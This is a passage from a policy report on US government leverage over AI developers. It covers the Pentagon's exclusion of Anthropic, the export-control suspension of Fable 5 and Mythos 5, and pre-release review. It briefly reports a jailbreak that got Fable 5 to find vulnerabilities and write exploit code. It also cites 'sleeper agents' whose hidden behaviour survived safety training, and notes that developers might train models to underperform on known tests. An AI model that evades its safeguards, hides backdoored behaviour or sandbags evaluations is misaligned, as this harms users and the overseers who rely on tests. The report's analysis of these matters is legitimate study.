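Testing bodies also work closely with security agencies. In November 2024 the American body, now called CAISI, set up a task force on national security risks that included the Defense Department and the NSA. Their involvement makes sense because people who carry out cyberattacks know what to test for. It also means that agencies help examine capabilities they might want to use. The American and British governments have described the purposes of their testing in general terms, but neither appears to have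 published a full account of which agencies can use the models and for which tasks.

Some agencies get models for their own work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. If Anthropic also supplied Mythos for the NSA's reported work against Chinese networks, the agency did not misuse it. To outsiders, though, that work would look much the same if the NSA had received the model only to help defend American systems.

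Because Mythos can find so many software flaws, agencies could more often face the choice behind WannaCry, whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. The White House published rules in 2017 for deciding whether agencies should disclose the flaws they find, and the NSA manages the process. No statute requires agencies to disclose any particular flaw. During the 30 days of early access that developers may give the government, an agency could use a new model to find flaws, then warn the companies affected or keep some flaws for its own operations. There is no public evidence that a testing body has withheld any flaws.

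AI could also change what agencies do with data they already hold. In a leaflet against renewing Section 702 without reform, the privacy group EPIC (2026) says the government wants to use AI on Americans' information collected under that law or bought from companies that sell personal data. EPIC does not show that agencies have begun doing this. The concern is still reasonable because the present rules depend heavily on counting and approving searches for named people. A system that read the whole collection and summarised anything unusual might reveal as much about an American as a search would, without anyone typing that person's name. The court and the government already disagree about whether using filters counts as a search.

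### What defenders of official access can claim

Public institutions uncovered or confirmed most of the abuses described here. The table shows how long some of them remained secret and who first exposed them.

| Practice | Began | Became public | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of international telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | Congressional investigators and the press |
| FBI operations against political groups | 1956 | 1971 | Activists who stole FBI files |
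| Wiretapping without court orders after 11 September | 2001 | 2005 | The press |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | 2001 | 2006 in part, 2013 in full | The press, then Snowden |
| FBI searches for protesters and donors | By 2020 | 2023 | Government reviewers and the surveillance court |

Leaks and journalists exposed most of the older programmes, and public institutions investigated them afterwards. Government lawyers found the improper FBI searches by checking the bureau's records, and reported them to a court that already had the power to demand changes. The public learned about the searches within a few years, whereas the copying of telegrams stayed secret for three decades. This suggests that a permanent court and routine audits work better than an occasional inquiry after a scandal. But the table can include only abuses that somebody discovered, and agencies may have hidden others.

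Tighter rules also seem to have worked. Even if the official counts miss some searches, FBI staff probably search for Americans much less often than they did in 2022. The court threatened that year to reduce the number of staff with access, and it can do so again, which gives the FBI a strong reason to comply.

These checks depend partly on the government they are meant to restrain. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the oversight board that had reviewed the telephone records, leaving it without a quorum. The missing surveillance opinion of March 2026 is a similar problem, because the public could not read the latest judgment on how a power was used while Congress considered renewing it.

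The strongest argument for official access is that inspectors need it to do their work. The oversight board could judge the telephone programme only because it could read classified files, and the British institute needed models with weaker safeguards to find some of the faults it reported to OpenAI. Refusing such access to AI testers would remove one opportunity for misuse, but it would also leave the public relying on developers' own accounts of what their models can do. Security agencies could still obtain the models by contract.

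## Purchasing power as leverage over AI companies

Security agencies can buy AI models, and a buyer as large as the US government can ask for changes to them. If a company refuses, the government can go to a competitor. Unlike an ordinary customer, it can also bar the company from federal work, press other firms to drop it, or order it to accept a contract. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used or threatened all of these measures against Anthropic.

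### Contract terms and exclusion

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. The clause lets the department use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Hegseth could demand this of every AI supplier at once without a new law from Congress.

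The department has wide legal discretion over how it uses AI. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own policy on them. Agencies can also buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI.

A government can exclude a supplier that rejects its terms. The usual procedure, called debarment, gives the company notice and a chance to reply. Two laws, intended mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems, let the Pentagon act faster against a "supply chain risk". Exclusion can cost a company far more than its own government contracts, because many defence contractors build products on other companies' models. A contractor that has to remove a model from its military work may find it simpler to stop using the model altogether.

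### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The president can also allocate scarce materials and services, pay firms to expand production and demand information from them, as Biden did with his reporting rule for AI developers.

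The Act does not clearly let the president take over a company. The 1950 version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Ackerman's plan to use the Act to confiscate AI companies would therefore probably need new legislation.

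It is also unclear whether the Act lets the government choose a supplier's terms. The Commerce Department's rules usually let a company reject a priority order if the customer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms and that it does not sell a Claude model trained to ignore them. But the rules also let the Department override these exceptions. The government could more easily defend an order to supply an existing model without two contract clauses than an order to train a new model, which might also violate the company's freedom of speech. No court appears to have settled either question.

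### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

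That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told the department that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

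Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

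Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban prevented military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

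The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if they stayed in force. That is at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, so most of the pressure came from the threat to Anthropic's other business.

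### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed two because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations, while a district court had to hear most of its other claims.

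In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures. In a four-page risk memo written after both announcements, the Pentagon argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being "increasingly hostile" in the press.

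The government replied that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo and also negotiated with Anthropic over the contract, emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also later explored uses of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

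Lin also found no evidence for the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. By August the government had stopped defending that claim and was arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, which could be true of any supplier's model.

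The designation also had procedural faults. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

Lin objected to what the government did beyond choosing another supplier. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

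### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges treated Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

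On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

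Lin had looked at what appear to be the same incidents and found them minor. The refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These facts make deliberate sabotage seem unlikely, but a commander who only needs to know whether the model will work would find them less reassuring.

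The majority found no violation of free speech, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

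Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The judges did not split along party lines, since a Republican president had nominated Henderson and Trump had nominated both judges in the majority.

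### Why two laws gave two results

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently. The table compares them and the rulings.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
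| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Court's view of the government's motive | It punished public criticism | It responded to a rejected contract term |
| Court's view of notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

A company can openly "manipulate" its own product for good reasons, but it is odd to say that a company "subverts" a customer's system by announcing in advance what its product won't do. The majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling a product. On that reading, the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in the opinion's words as quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions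 about the other law.

The wording explains only part of the difference. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are easier to see as punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon itself uses. Still, both courts had to decide why the government acted against Anthropic during the same few days, and they reached different conclusions.

The majority's definition of "manipulate" also excludes very few suppliers, because almost every software company arranges how its product behaves. The law would then depend heavily on the Pentagon's judgement of which suppliers are dangerous, and the majority was reluctant to question that judgement. The argument for deferring to the Pentagon is that a hidden fault in a model could kill people, and testing may not find it. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survived safety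 training, which suggests that this worry is reasonable, but it applies to OpenAI's models as well.

### Since the September ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

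The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for their other customers. Anthropic says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

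Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that his complaint had broadened to say the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin, however, found that Anthropic had insisted on only two restrictions. Michael may have meant its commercial terms, which are stricter. The same report repeats CNBC's account that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so the two restrictions did not make Claude useless in combat.

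### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In July it said that its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two of these restrictions sound like the ones Anthropic lost its contracts for defending.

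The exact wording of OpenAI's limits could explain why the Pentagon accepted them. A clause that bans only surveillance that is already illegal would be compatible with "all lawful uses", but a clause that bans all mass surveillance of Americans would not. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear which kind of clause is in its deal. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", but he was describing a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business from Anthropic. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits, which makes its case for excluding Anthropic much weaker.

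The Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and xAI in 2025, but much less is public about their terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and his January memo applied to them too, so they have probably accepted "any lawful use".

### Punishing a critic or controlling a supplier

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's side. The institute argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael's account of the negotiations supports this. He says Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of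 their limits. An army would not want to depend on a company answering the phone during an attack. Amodei is also unelected, and an executive with worse judgement could impose worse limits.

But Anthropic was not stopping the government from using another company's model. It offered to leave, and Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers. A company that refuses to sell something has much less power over military policy if the government can buy it elsewhere. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, the argument for overriding it would have been far stronger.

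The view that the state punished a check on its power rests mainly on the measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Agencies with no part in warfare had to drop Claude, and private firms received an order that the government later admitted had no legal basis. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. This is good evidence that officials will use public purchasing to punish a company. The courts stopped part of it, but other suppliers had already seen what could happen to a company that refused.

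The Pentagon's demand for freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose is weaker evidence of entrenchment. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to watch Americans or that doing so would have helped Trump's party. Officials may simply have disliked a supplier telling them what to do, as many customers would.

The September ruling may matter more for entrenchment than the dispute that led to it. The majority counted restrictions trained into a model as evidence of a security risk, even though it accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good. A developer that wants military customers now has a reason to omit such restrictions, including any that would make a model refuse to help with a seizure of power. Anthropic could keep its limits because it had investors and many other customers, but a small company that earned most of its income from defence work would probably have signed.

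## Control over which models may be released

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it decided which models the armed forces and their suppliers could use for military work. A government that controls releases also decides which models everyone else can use. Officials can use this power to protect the public, for example by holding back a model until its developer fixes a dangerous fault. They can also use it to help their allies. Frontier developers are often only a few months apart, so an official who approves one company's model in a week and its rival's in three months gives the first company a large advantage. An approval process can also protect established firms from competition even if every official is honest, because a new competitor may not have the money or staff to complete it.

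To outsiders, all of these can look like an official asking for more time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported such a case, but if the rules were secret, the Democrats might never find out.

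### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A small group of organisations that defend computer networks got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

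Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

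Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost it too. National Law Review (2026) warned them that even an automated request sent on behalf of a foreign employee might break the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access without warning. They conclude that countries without their own frontier developers have access only as a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days.

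The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also builds its own, so Amazon's motives are hard to guess. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm this to a House committee, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

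### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item, if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licence applications normally do, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review.

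Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was new in several ways:

- The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule covered only model weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.
- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
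- It used a rule about military intelligence agencies in certain countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubt the department already has it. Within a week of the order, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that it appeared to be "a significant new application" of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

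These are good reasons to doubt the order was lawful, but the courts may never decide. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The government could now argue that the case is moot because the controls are no longer in force. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review, as the statute's text on govinfo shows. People usually rely on that Act to challenge a federal agency in court. Without it, a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it will struggle to win by showing that their decision was unreasonable.

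### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence agencies might use the models, which was a reasonable worry. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only safeguards keep Fable 5 users from those abilities, and officials who had just learned of one jailbreak could not know how many others there were. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

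Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

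Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same tasks, and that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in these results, but other researchers could check them. If the results are right, the order did little to protect anyone from the reported technique, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from another model. The tests could not rule out a worse, undiscovered jailbreak. But the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was hard to justify in either case, since some of them might have helped to repair the safeguards.

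Some people suspected that the order was retaliation, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain designation. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the president, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after the launch of its model, with a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

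### Partial relief and the lifting of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time allowing Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which made some sense because its users were defending critical infrastructure and the government knew who they were. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a single cabinet secretary could add or remove users of one of the most powerful hacking tools without publishing any criteria.

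He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, writes that the company promised in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list also includes early access for government testers to new models and their safeguards, help from the company's technical staff, and computing power for government research. Anthropic continued to coordinate with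 the government over which other organisations should get Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence.

A safety regulator might ask for most of these things. But Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter has no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Nobody has published the exact terms either, so outsiders could not check a later secretary's claim that Anthropic had broken a promise.

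Lutnick also wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An official who approves a model for release is in effect licensing it, regardless of the legal term.

### The June order on pre-release review

Officially, the United States has no body that licenses model releases. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

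Agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models the voluntary framework covers, and the director of the NSA makes the final decision, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The government also helps choose the trusted partners. A Cato Institute analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration.

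The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed it without a statute anyway. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable, arguing that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major test of the voluntary scheme. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for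 a general release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it runs out. It recommends letting developers release a model once the time is up, since officials could otherwise block it by doing nothing.

De facto licensing means that developers need official approval to release a model although no statute requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order in similar terms on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) uses the phrase itself. The best evidence for it came from Kessler in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the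 models of any developer that ignored the order's process, and that companies now knew this, according to S&P Global. The process is therefore voluntary only for companies willing to risk an order like Anthropic's. No company appears to have refused and tested the threat in court, so nobody knows how much of this power would survive there.

Members of both parties criticised the approach at the same hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

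### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed rules for these reviews on 1 August but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they were still secret in September. In October, Conner was still asking which models the rules cover and who has read them. He also asked whether the rules stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, the UK AI Security Institute could lose the early access that let it find faults in OpenAI's safeguards.

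Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats an Axios report that the framework exempts open-source models and restricts developers' internal use of a new model during the 30-day review. That restriction would hamper developers, because they use their best models to help build the next ones.

The White House showed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out small and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies, which can prepare for rules their competitors have never seen. If the leaked description of the exemption is accurate, many of those competitors are exempt from review for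 now. But they can't confirm this, and investors might hesitate to fund a company that could unexpectedly face a review.

Some secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. Publishing the deadlines, the appeal procedure or the rules for choosing trusted partners would cause neither problem.

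The exemption for open models is also debatable on safety grounds. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Open models are therefore less dangerous for now, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be too capable after its release.

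### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It mainly concerns how companies check themselves and gives the government no new power to block a model. But Lutnick's letter of 30 June shows how officials can attach legal consequences to a voluntary promise.

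A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Congress has not passed a law defining the Force's powers, so Clayton has to rely on the powers agencies already have.

The choice of Clayton gives more of the oversight of AI to people who also want to use it. The NSA, whose director decides which models need a review, already had this conflict of interest. A model that finds flaws in foreign networks is more useful to an intelligence agency while few others have it, so officials have a motive to delay its release. There is no public evidence that Clayton or the NSA director has delayed a release for this reason.

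### Published powers in Europe and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but they must notify it within two weeks once the model's training passes 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the dangers. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

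The Commission could therefore remove a popular model from sale, as Lutnick did. But it would have to act on grounds set out in a published law and hear the developer's side, and the developer could appeal to the EU's courts. These powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say how well the Commission will use them. A slow procedure could do harm if a model were already helping attackers.

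China also publishes its rules. Since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024. The rules forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard calls for companies to test their models with questions the models should refuse, and to check that they refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

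The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that China's registration process turned into licensing and gave the government a veto over the output of AI products. It warns that an American administration could similarly demand concessions from a company whose revenue depends on approval. China's published rules openly protect the party in power, so publishing the rules is not enough to prevent entrenchment.

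| Measure | Is it binding? | Are the rules public? | Can a developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review | Officially voluntary | The June order is, but the test and the August framework are secret | No known procedure |
| US export control letter | Yes, with criminal penalties | The statute is, but officials write privately to one company | Only on narrow grounds in court |
| White House accord | No | Yes | There is no legal decision to appeal |
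| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines | Yes | Yes, to the EU's courts |
| Chinese registration | Yes | Mostly | In principle, but the courts are under Communist Party leadership |

### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

Officials who control releases may serve the companies they regulate as well as themselves. The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do alone, and that one of the most valuable of these is keeping out new competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

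Such rules survive because a few firms share the gains while the costs are spread across everyone. If a rule lets three companies charge 300 million customers an extra dollar a year, each company gains $100 million and has good reason to spend heavily on lobbyists to protect it. A customer's one-dollar loss is too small to justify spending an afternoon opposing the rule. The firms also know more about the rule than the public does, and the entrepreneurs it deters may never form a company that could complain.

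The theory has limits. Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978 even though most large airlines opposed it. A rule can also protect both the public and established firms, as medical licensing does, so a rule that benefits a company is not necessarily bad.

In AI, the barrier would come mostly from costs that do not rise much with a company's size, such as lawyers, safety testers and weeks of delay. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that brings in $50 million. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that this matters. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the largest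 suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. Large technology companies had lobbied against parts of the GDPR, so a rule can favour established firms even when they did not ask for it.

### Do frontier developers want to exclude competitors?

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and argued that its support for state laws was damaging start-ups. The suspicion has some history. In May 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models.

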